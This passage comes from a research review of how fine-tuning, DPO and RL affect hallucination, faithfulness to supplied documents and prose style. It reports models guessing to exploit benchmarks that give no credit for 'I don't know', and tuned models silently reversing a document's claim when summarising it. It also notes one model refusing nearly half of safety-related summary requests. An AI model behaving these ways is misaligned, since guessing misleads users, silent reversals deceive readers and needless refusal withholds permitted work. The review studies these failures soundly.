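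The number game also requires the generator to produce a new string every time, so it can't decline to answer. The list of candidates can be the worst possible one, and every candidate on it counts as a serious possibility, whereas training on the web gives good reason to weight some candidates above others. The results describe behavior as the number of examples grows without limit, so they can't be used to predict how a particular model will behave after 6 trillion tokens.

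The positive result also applies only loosely to post-training. It requires correctly labelled examples that eventually rule out every wrong candidate. In preference data, raters may have rejected a response for being dull or badly organised, and the preferred response may also contain false statements. The proofs support training on labelled errors, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF provides enough of them.

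### Tuning on facts that the model never learned

Even if base models hallucinate because they lack facts, adding facts during tuning can make them hallucinate more. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short factual questions of 12 types, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

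To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as unknown if all of these answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions. They grouped the other facts by how often the model's most probable answer was right. They then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

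The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. When the team stopped training at the point where the model did best on separate questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and the unknown facts had become harmful. The team summarised the relationship with a fitted line:

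$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. If half the data is unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the line predicts 40.6% accuracy on new questions. If the model has learned the unknown half too, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%. On seven types of question that were not in the tuning data, learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy, though by less than half as much.

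The next table gives the accuracy of models tuned on only one category of facts or on a natural mix. "Reliable facts" are those the base model got right with all ten sets of examples.

| Facts in the tuning data | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Reliable facts, stopped early | Reliable facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
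| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only when sampled | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 56% of the questions that its base version had reliably got right. This is strong evidence that tuning can cause hallucination about things a model used to know. But the bottom row, which shows training on a natural mix with many unknown facts, is a better guide to ordinary practice. There, the model lost less than two points even after far too much training. Stopping early avoided most of the damage.

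The middle of the table shows that facts the model got right only some of the time were more useful than facts it always got right, mostly because they improved its answers to other questions it answered inconsistently. A developer who kept only the facts the model always got right would lose that benefit.

Gekhman and colleagues treated a fall in accuracy as a sign of hallucination, which is reasonable because the models had learned to answer every question. But the experiment can't show whether the tuned model had lost the facts or only stopped producing them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a later finding that favours the second explanation. After a model learns a new fact, the words in the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so new answers may be replacing old ones only in the model's output.

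### How tuning shapes a model's guesses

Tuning also determines how a model responds to questions it can't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model learns a "blind guess" from unfamiliar tuning examples. It can't connect those questions to their answers, but it can still lower its loss by learning what the answers tend to look like. It then gives the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

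They tested this by tuning Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the familiar questions had evenly spread answers, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The models tuned on each set both did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's guesses approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's moved towards half B and half C.

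An experiment with TriviaQA shows how to use this effect against hallucination. Kang and colleagues tuned three models on the same questions:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions only, the model increasingly said "I don't know" when it met unfamiliar questions.
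- With "I don't know" as the answer to the same number of questions chosen at random, the model said it about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

The third model shows that training examples of admitting ignorance have to match the gaps in the knowledge of the model being tuned. This is a problem for the common practice of tuning a model on responses written by people or by a stronger model, because a response that is honest for its author may teach the tuned model to assert things it doesn't know.

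Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. In one version, a correct answer scored 2 points, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both scored −3. The other version changed only the score for "I don't know", to 0. A random guess among four options scores $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average, which is better than the score for "I don't know" in the first version but worse than that in the second. With the same training method, this change in reward alone led the first model to increasingly guess on unfamiliar questions and the second to increasingly decline to answer.

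A program can't easily check every claim in a long response, such as a biography, so developers rely on a reward model. That model can also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects, and Kang and colleagues found that overrewarding false claims does more harm than underrewarding true ones. In their experiments, reinforcement learning with reward models trained to be cautious about unfamiliar claims made biographies and plot summaries more factual than either supervised tuning or reinforcement learning with standard reward models did.

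### Wrong words from the tuning data

The blind guess concerns the general form of an answer. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* that models also take specific wrong words from the tuning examples. They compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added numbers and so limits how much the model can change. Their main results come from Llama 2 models tuned on sets of 1,000 to 326,000 instructions.

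A token in a tuned model's response was counted as "shifted" if it was not among the base model's top three choices at that point. With LoRA, the shifted tokens were mostly words that open a sentence or set its style, such as "However" and "typically", while full fine-tuning shifted words of all kinds. In a Llama 2 7B model fully tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, about 81% of the words that began with a shifted token also appeared somewhere in the tuning data.

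That figure is weaker evidence of borrowing than it looks, because a collection of 52,000 instructions and responses contains most common English words, and many of the words in any response would appear there by coincidence. It would be more informative if compared with the same count for words that the base model was already likely to produce. Ghosh and colleagues also report that when a response contains a false detail, the detail often comes from a tuning example on a similar subject. This is more convincing, since a specific wrong name is less likely to appear in a related example by coincidence.

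They found that the style of the examples was a separate cause of hallucination. Many responses in the tuning data are long and detailed, so the model learns to write at length even when it has little information to give. In several cases, it began with a correct answer and then added invented details. Tuning on a simplified version of the same data gave shorter responses without those details.

GPT-4 rated LoRA models tuned on 1,000 examples as more factual than fully tuned models trained on up to 326 times as much data. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that hallucination increases as a model learns more of the new information in its tuning data. But the result comes from 2023 models and public datasets, and other models wrote many of those datasets. It shows that a poor dataset does more damage when a model learns it thoroughly, but not that full fine-tuning has to increase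 hallucination.

### When guessing pays

Developers have known since at least 2024 how to train a model to say "I don't know", so something else must explain why models still hallucinate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, blame how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Saying "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

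Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $L$ points and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - L(1-p)$$

With no penalty, an answer that has a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 points on average. If an error costs 3 points, the same answer is worth $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$, so the model should decline. Guessing pays only when $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$:

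| Cost of an error | Guess only if more likely to be right than | Value of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. This kind of scoring can rank a model higher even when it makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

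Benchmarks influence hallucination indirectly, when developers choose the data, methods and checkpoints that give the best scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that a benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, but it doesn't measure how strong the indirect influence is, so its explanation for why hallucination persists is plausible but untested. There is better evidence that the rewards used in training affect hallucination, because Kang and colleagues changed only the reward and got either a model that guessed or one that declined to answer.

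RLVR often uses the same all-or-nothing scoring, so one lucky guess can make guessing more likely and "I don't know" less likely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same research, Vempala says post-training in general makes hallucination worse, which seems too broad. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some hallucinations, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A reward that penalises errors would also favour caution.

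### How often recent models give false answers

Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, the model gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. The table shows percentages of all questions, calculated from the models' average scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors, so they may be off by about a point.

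| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Without the safeguard, the models gave false answers to between 28% and 47% of the questions. The questions are obscure (for example, when a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president), so these high rates are weak evidence of how often the models give false answers in everyday use. The team also ran the models with default settings and didn't try to make the comparison between developers fair.

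Knowledge and caution vary independently. Gemini 3 Pro got almost twice as many questions right as Claude Opus 4.5, but the two models got nearly the same share wrong because Claude declined to answer a third of the questions. Claude came last when errors carried no penalty and second when each error carried a one-point penalty.

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some right ones, lowering accuracy by amounts ranging from 3 points for Claude to 13 for Grok. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the question stated the scoring rule, however, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. It helped even when the penalty was zero because the team then had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

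Even without the safeguard, stating a one-point penalty in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Some of their hallucination was therefore a default that a prompt could change, as with other suppressed abilities. But the models were still overconfident: with stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

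### Whether less hallucination means less creativity

Reducing hallucination doesn't always make a model less creative. A 2025 comparison of three methods for reducing hallucination found no consistent effect on divergent creativity, the ability to come up with many different ideas. One method raised it, one lowered it, and the third barely changed it. The proofs about generation in the limit suggest that a model has to narrow its output to avoid errors, but if that were generally true in practice, all three methods should have lowered creativity.

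The safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment shows how such a loss could happen. It works for facts because a model tends to repeat an answer it has learned, whereas invented answers tend to vary. For open-ended requests, agreement between responses is a poor sign of quality. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 80% of its responses and uses each of 20 other images in 1%. Keeping only the metaphors that came up twice in a row would raise the share of rivers to 99.7%.

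Training against errors can also discourage speculation, but Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the training examples, since their model learned to decline unfamiliar questions and still answered the others. A developer could include requests for fiction and bold hypotheses in the tuning data, with responses that avoid hallucination by making clear what is invented or uncertain.

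## Whether tuning makes models less faithful to a supplied text

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a leaflet that gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 500 metres. The real height is 330 metres. A faithful summary would repeat the leaflet's error. Changing the figure to 330 would make the summary true but unfaithful, and would mislead an editor who was checking the leaflet for mistakes. A model can avoid this conflict by reporting the leaflet's figure and noting separately that it is wrong.

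Faithfulness to a supplied text differs from accuracy without one. Researchers often test faithfulness with false texts because, when the text is true, a correct answer could come from either the text or the model's memory.

### An early trade-off in both directions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions from supplied passages and to summarise articles. They then trained it on general instructions and conversations, leaving out examples that came with a text. After the second step, GPT-4's rating of its instruction following rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on abstractive tasks, where the model writes its own sentences instead of copying a phrase. A separate model scored faithfulness by checking whether the passage implied each sentence of the response.

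The second step also made responses longer, which left more room for unsupported statements. To control for length, Wu and colleagues looked separately at responses no longer than the reference answer and responses more than 100 tokens longer than it. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, but more in the group with longer responses, so length explains only part of the drop.

The reverse experiment started with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on conversations. Training on the text-bound tasks made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Its responses also became shorter, and judge models tend to give shorter responses lower scores. On one set of requests, the score fell by 36.8% overall but by 22.0% among responses whose length had barely changed. The shorter responses may therefore account for about two-fifths of that drop.

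In both experiments, the second training step left out the kind of data that had taught the first skill. The results show that each skill declines when later training omits such data, but not that the two skills are incompatible. The first experiment also measured the drop in faithfulness relative to a model already trained to be faithful, so it doesn't show that instruction tuning made LLaMA less faithful than its base version.

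Training on a mixture of both kinds of data helped, and Wu and colleagues improved on it with a method called RESET. They sampled several responses to each prompt from the mixed model, scored them for faithfulness, instruction-following and task performance, and trained the model further on the best ones. With 8,000 examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% compared with plain mixing, while instruction-following held steady. A higher-quality set a third of that size raised faithfulness by up to 31.3%. Both models date from 2023, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current models.

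### Why reliance on the text rises and then falls

Goyal, Baek and colleagues measured faithfulness throughout instruction tuning in *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024). They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three general datasets (Tülu, UltraChat and Alpaca) and tested at intervals how often each model followed a prompt that contradicted what it had learned in pre-training. The tests included altered biographies of real people, passages about invented world events, and requests to end a well-known saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

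When Llama 2 was tuned on Tülu, its reliance on the supplied text rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. The same rise and fall appeared across the models and datasets. Scores on standard tests, including one for reading comprehension, kept improving, so a developer who watched only those tests would have missed the decline. Even after the decline, Llama 2 was slightly more faithful to the supplied text than it had been before tuning.

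Goyal and colleagues attribute the two phases to two kinds of training example, those that require the model to use the supplied text and those that don't. If a passage says that someone called Emmy played the violin, the model needs the passage to say which instrument Emmy played, but if the passage is about Einstein, the model can answer from memory.

Early in tuning, examples like Emmy's influence the weights most because the model does badly on them. For a single token, the push towards the right answer is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. Suppose $p$ starts at 2% for Emmy and 60% for Einstein. The pushes are then 0.98 and 0.40, and the model learns to read the passage. Once $p$ reaches 95% for Emmy and 75% for Einstein, the pushes are 0.05 and 0.25. The Einstein examples now have more influence, and the model can reduce its remaining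 loss on them by relying more on memory.

They prove that this can happen in a transformer with one layer. The proof tracks the balance between the answer in the text and the remembered one:

$$M = \frac{p_{\mathrm{text}}}{p_{\mathrm{text}} + p_{\mathrm{memory}}}$$

Under simplifying assumptions and with a suitable learning rate, $M$ rises in the first training step and falls in the second. A two-step proof for such a small network can't establish the cause in a large one, so the team's experiments with Llama 2 and Alpaca provide stronger evidence:

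- Removing examples that mentioned countries or their capitals did not prevent the decline on questions about capitals. Newly memorised facts were therefore not the main cause.
- Keeping only the examples that came with a text, about 30% of the dataset, did not prevent it either.
- Removing the quarter of examples whose responses were easiest to predict without the text almost eliminated it.

The last change also lowered scores on standard tests. Adding examples with deliberately false texts, about a tenth as many as Alpaca contains, made the model follow altered biographies more often but did not improve its results on the altered sayings. Its accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test with true passages, fell from 76% to 62%.

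### The chat template and the scarcity of text-dependent examples

A model can also fail to use a text that doesn't contradict anything it has learned. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. They compared eight open base models from five families with the tuned versions their developers had released. Most of the tuned models made more mistakes than their base versions when the prompt used the chat template's markers.

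The tuned models did better without the template, and some beat their base versions. For example, Llama 2 13B Chat recovered 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. Tuning had therefore suppressed their ability to find the sentence rather than erased it.

Wang and colleagues also looked at attention, the weight that a network gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. The template reduced attention to the user's text and increased attention to the beginning of the assistant's response. When they shifted attention back to the user's text in the 13B model, its recall rose to 93.8%, recovering about half of what it had lost with the template. Its score on DROP, which also requires arithmetic, fell slightly. The shift in attention is probably only part of the explanation.

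They attribute the shift to how few tuning examples require close attention to the user's text. They counted an example as text-dependent if more than 60% of the response's attention went to the user's messages, as measured in one layer of a small tuned model. By this standard, 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT were text-dependent, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. These shares depend heavily on the threshold, with WizardLM's falling from 34% at a threshold of 50% to 6% at 80%.

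The choice of dataset affected recall much more than these shares might suggest. When the team tuned Llama 2 7B themselves, its recall was 34% with ShareGPT and 98.5% with UltraChat. Both runs used instruction tuning and a chat template, so neither is enough to cause the failure. However, the datasets differ in other ways besides text-dependence. WizardLM had the largest share of text-dependent examples, but tuning on it produced recall of only 74%, even in an easier test with shorter texts.

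Wang and colleagues then added a special marker to the text-dependent instructions during tuning. Users could later include this marker when they wanted the model to rely on a text. With ShareGPT, the marker raised Llama 2's recall from 34% to 70% but lowered its chat score from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. With WizardLM, both scores rose. The model may also learn to associate the marker with other features the marked examples share, such as their style, especially when there are few marked examples.

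### Tuning with and without a supplied text

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. They tuned three base models on similar instructions with and without the relevant texts, using about 29,000 examples. They then tested the models on 11 question sets with supplied passages, including one whose passages conflict with what models usually learn. The scores are percentages.

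| Base model | All sets, tuned without texts | All sets, tuned with texts | Conflicting passages, tuned without texts | Conflicting passages, tuned with texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The models tuned with texts did worse when they had to answer from memory, but Llama 3.1's average on general language tests was almost the same either way (68.4 with texts and 68.2 without). Lee and colleagues also tuned models on false facts. Models tuned without a passage memorised the false facts more strongly and forgot more of their earlier knowledge than models tuned with one, which could copy the answer instead of memorising it. Tuning on unfamiliar facts can cause hallucination, and supplying the text could therefore limit the damage.

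An equal mixture of the two kinds of example gave the best balance in a single model. Two separate models, one for requests that included a text and one for the rest, did even better. The comparison doesn't include the base models, so it shows how the tuning data affects faithfulness but not whether tuning made either model more or less faithful.

Greater reliance on supplied texts also makes a model easier to mislead. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on exam questions. Each question came with eight documents, and none, four or all of them were from the right subject. Models trained with more documents from the right subject were more accurate when the test documents supported the right answer, but less accurate when the test documents supported a wrong answer or when the test included no documents.

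They found a similar trade-off between reading and remembering in pre-training, so it isn't specific to tuning. Small models trained on the same number of tokens, but with context lengths ranging from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Performance on questions without a supplied text peaked at a context length of around 2,048 tokens and then declined. If a model can find information in the text during training, it gets less practice at storing that information in its weights.

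### Newer models and texts that contradict what they have learned

In more recent models, preference training seems to do more damage than SFT. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents for models to summarise. The documents in each pair differed only in their main claim, which agreed with what models had learned in one and contradicted it in the other. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study. The "faithfulness gap" is the share of summaries that are faithful when the claim agrees with what models had learned, minus the share when the claim contradicts it. Summaries with a separate, open disclaimer count as faithful.

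Between SFT and DPO, the gap grew from 4 to 31 percentage points in Tülu 3 70B, from 6 to 26 in Tülu 3 8B, and from 5 to 11 in Olmo 3 7B. RLVR then made little difference. On safety-related documents, the share of faithful summaries from Tülu 3 70B fell from 91% to 36% with DPO, while the share that reversed the document's claim without notice rose from 6% to 47%. Such a summary might describe a treatment as safe when the document described it as dangerous.

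The gap combines failures that differ greatly in how serious they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap with a plain request, at 32 points, but on safety-related documents it refused 47% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1% of the time. Refusing is unhelpful but doesn't mislead the reader. The scoring also counts a summary as unfaithful if it changes "confirmed" to "claims", which a careful human editor might do.

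The documents may also exaggerate the risk of reversals, because they present false claims in an official tone. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. With a direct request, the models were unfaithful to 37 to 46% of the posts. But only two of all 4,592 responses, which included those written after step-by-step reasoning, reversed a claim. Most of the unfaithful responses softened the claim.

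To test the role of safety training, the team tuned Llama 3.1 8B with and without the safety examples in Tülu 3's data. Leaving them out raised faithfulness on safety-related documents by 7.5 points after DPO, but the overall gap shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2 points because faithfulness fell slightly on factual and mathematical documents. In another run, they rebuilt the DPO pairs so that a faithful summary of a contradictory document became the preferred response, which halved the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

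In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included the base model in their comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers, then changed one fact in each test paper so that the right answer changed too. They used two kinds of SFT and on-policy distillation, in which a smaller model writes responses and a larger one supplies target probabilities for each token. "Kept old answer" is the percentage of initially correct answers that the model repeated after the change.

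| Training | Right, original paper | Right, changed paper | Kept old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| SFT on answers | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| Distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Distillation with paired papers | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |

Every kind of training appeared to improve performance on the original papers, but led to worse performance than the base model's on the changed ones. After distillation, the model was also less likely to decline to answer when the team deleted the evidence it needed (14.4% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the base model). The rate at which models repeated the original answer rose most on questions where the base model already favoured that answer without seeing the paper.

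Training on both versions of each paper recovered much of the loss, as the last row shows. Showing the larger model exactly which passage contained the evidence worked better still. The smaller model, which was not given this information, then got 60.6% right on the original papers and 52.6% on the changed ones, and it kept the old answer only 14.8% of the time. It beat the base model on all three measures. The loss therefore depended on how the model was trained, at least for this model and task.

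### Beliefs stated in the prompt

Sometimes the supplied text is only a remark by the user. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts and wrote false statements about them in 19 styles. After a statement such as "The capital of France is London", they asked the model whether London was the capital and, separately, whether Paris was. They counted the model as yielding if it said yes to London and no to Paris, and included only facts that it got right without the false statement.

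In most comparisons, base models agreed with the false statements at least as often as their tuned versions did. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed 18.1% more than its base version. Larger Llama and Gemma models agreed less than smaller ones, while the tuned Qwen models agreed often at every size.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that added context lowered the accuracy of base models from three families by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5%. Accuracy fell by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5% in the tuned versions.

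Counting this resistance as a loss would be odd, because someone who mistakenly says that London is the capital of France and then asks about Paris probably wants the truth, while someone who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" wants the model to accept the premise. Across all the models, suppositions and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were more persuasive than average, and "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was less persuasive. These differences are sensible, but a single rate of agreement would not show them.

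How a model should treat a document also depends on the request. A search assistant should prefer a recent page to its outdated memory, but it shouldn't repeat an obvious hoax as fact. If someone asks what the hoax page claims, however, the assistant should report it accurately. Goyal and colleagues accept that the best balance between the supplied text and the model's memory varies with the use.

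Asking for faithfulness in the prompt doesn't reliably make models more faithful. Zahraei and colleagues tried this with 15 models and found a median improvement of 8.8 points, but five models got worse. Their instruction told models not to add knowledge, opinion or judgement, which ruled out the open disclaimers that Gemma 3 12B had often added when reporting false claims. Its faithfulness on safety and social topics fell by 26 points.

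### The training mix matters more than tuning as such

The same tuning method can make a model more or less faithful depending on the training data. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of responses in which the preferred one followed a false text and the rejected one gave the real answer. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed the text on their simplest test, and accuracy on TruthfulQA.

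| Model | Followed text, before | Followed text, after | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 61.5 | 92.3 | 32.9 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 35.8 | 69.7 | 40.8 | 41.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 39.3 | 78.6 | 54.7 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 24.0 | 74.3 | 42.8 | 43.0 |

Context-DPO raised the share of responses that followed the text by 35% to 280% of its starting level, averaged over three tests. Bi and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't harm a model's knowledge, and the small changes on TruthfulQA support this. But a multiple-choice test about misconceptions covers little of what a model knows, so it could miss losses elsewhere. All four models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results also don't show whether Context-DPO made them more faithful than their base versions.

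Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, repeated this kind of training on five tuned models. Among answers that matched either the text or what the model remembered, the share that matched the text rose from 36–59% to 94–98%. The gain was much smaller on a different test, where Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 56% to 65%. On HotpotQA, an ordinary question-answering test, the score stayed the same for the smallest Qwen model but fell from 0.566 to 0.536 for a larger one and by 0.095 for Llama 3.2 3B.

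Before any of this training, Gupta and Gupta found a pattern in the starting model's internal activity that distinguished following the text from answering from memory. Strengthening the pattern in the starting model produced 35% of DPO's gain, and weakening it after DPO removed most of the gain. DPO therefore seems mainly to have strengthened an ability the model already had.

Rewarding correct answers alone did much less to make the model follow the supplied text. Reinforcement learning on ordinary questions raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's HotpotQA score from 0.442 to 0.563, but the rate at which it followed contradictory texts rose only from 55.8% to 56.9%. This makes sense if the training passages are true, because the model then gets the same reward whether it reads the answer in the passage or remembers it.

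The tuning data also affects which texts a model follows. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, found that SFT made four Llama and OLMo 2 models favour texts that were short, fluent and worded like the question. DPO removed these preferences in one Llama model, but in another, trained on different pairs, it strengthened the preference for texts that resembled the question. These changes broadly matched how the preferred responses differed from the rejected ones in each dataset.

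There is less evidence about the net effect of a full, modern training process, because many of these studies start from a tuned model. Zahraei and colleagues did compare the stages of Olmo 3 7B Instruct with its base model, by checking whether each version gave faithful summaries a higher probability than unfaithful ones. All versions favoured the faithful summaries overall. Compared with the base model, the finished model favoured them less strongly on safety-related topics, with the sharpest drop at DPO, but more strongly on other topics.

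## Whether tuning makes models write worse

A response can be accurate and faithful to its source and still be badly written. Writing can be bad in several ways, and a model may improve in one while getting worse in another. Its sentences may be hard to follow. Its stories may be flat, with little change of pace, emotion or style. Its responses may be so alike that they seem stale, even if each would be fine alone. Or readers may simply prefer other writing. Researchers can measure the first three problems from the text, but few have also asked readers about the same texts.

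### How tuned prose differs from human prose

The clearest evidence concerns grammar and vocabulary. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of human-written texts, including academic articles, news, fiction and television scripts, and asked each to write 500 more words in the same style. They compared each continuation with the human author's own on 66 features of grammar and style compiled by the linguist Douglas Biber.

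The tuned models wrote dense prose full of nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses (as in "Leaning on the rail, she watched the boats") 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts.

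The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates, while Meta's tuned versions shared many of GPT-4o's stylistic patterns. Simple classifiers usually told a tuned model's text from human text with more than 90% accuracy, but their accuracy was only about 75% for the base models. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

This is good evidence that post-training caused much of the style, because the base and tuned versions of Llama share their pre-training. It doesn't show which stage of post-training was responsible, since Meta's tuned versions have been through all of them. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that newer models still overuse participial clauses and nominalisations in every kind of writing it tested, except for Qwen models in stories written to a prompt.

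Prose that differs from the human average isn't necessarily worse, and academic writers also use many nominalisations. Reinhart and colleagues' stronger criticism is that tuned models write this way even when continuing informal speech, where it doesn't fit.

People who write with a model's help may also pick up these habits. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, which found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. This reduces variety across writers, even if each text reads well.

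### Flatter stories

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked at how a story changes from sentence to sentence. They cut stories off at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had four checkpoints from Olmo's 32B Instruct line write the rest. Each checkpoint wrote five endings from each point, and the team compared them with the author's own. The stories came from three collections:

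- 3,023 stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019
- 230 stories that 28 recruited writers produced in guided workshops
- 100 stories from StoryStar, a free self-publishing site

To measure thematic unevenness, the team turned each sentence into an embedding and calculated the distance $d$ between each sentence and the next. Unevenness is the spread of those distances divided by their average:

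$$\text{unevenness} = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(d)}{\mathrm{mean}(d)}$$

A story scores high if it spends ten sentences on a dinner and then jumps to a funeral twenty years later, and low if it moves on by about the same amount with every sentence.

A classifier also labeled each sentence with its main emotion. The table shows the results for the *New Yorker* stories. The last three columns give the percentage of sentences in each category.

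| Who wrote the ending | Unevenness | Below human level | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 0.104 | – | 20.0 | 21.0 | 28.7 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 8.0% | 46.6 | 32.5 | 13.2 |
| After SFT | 0.089 | 15.1% | 10.6 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 22.2% | 8.4 | 13.6 | 43.1 |
| After RLVR | 0.081 | 22.2% | 7.7 | 13.0 | 45.1 |

Unevenness fell after SFT and again after DPO, and didn't change after RLVR. The average step between sentences was slightly larger in the finished model's stories than in the human ones (1.167 compared with 1.133), but the steps varied less in size. In the other two collections, the base model's unevenness was at or just above the human level, while the finished model's was 17% below it for the workshop stories and 23% below it for StoryStar.

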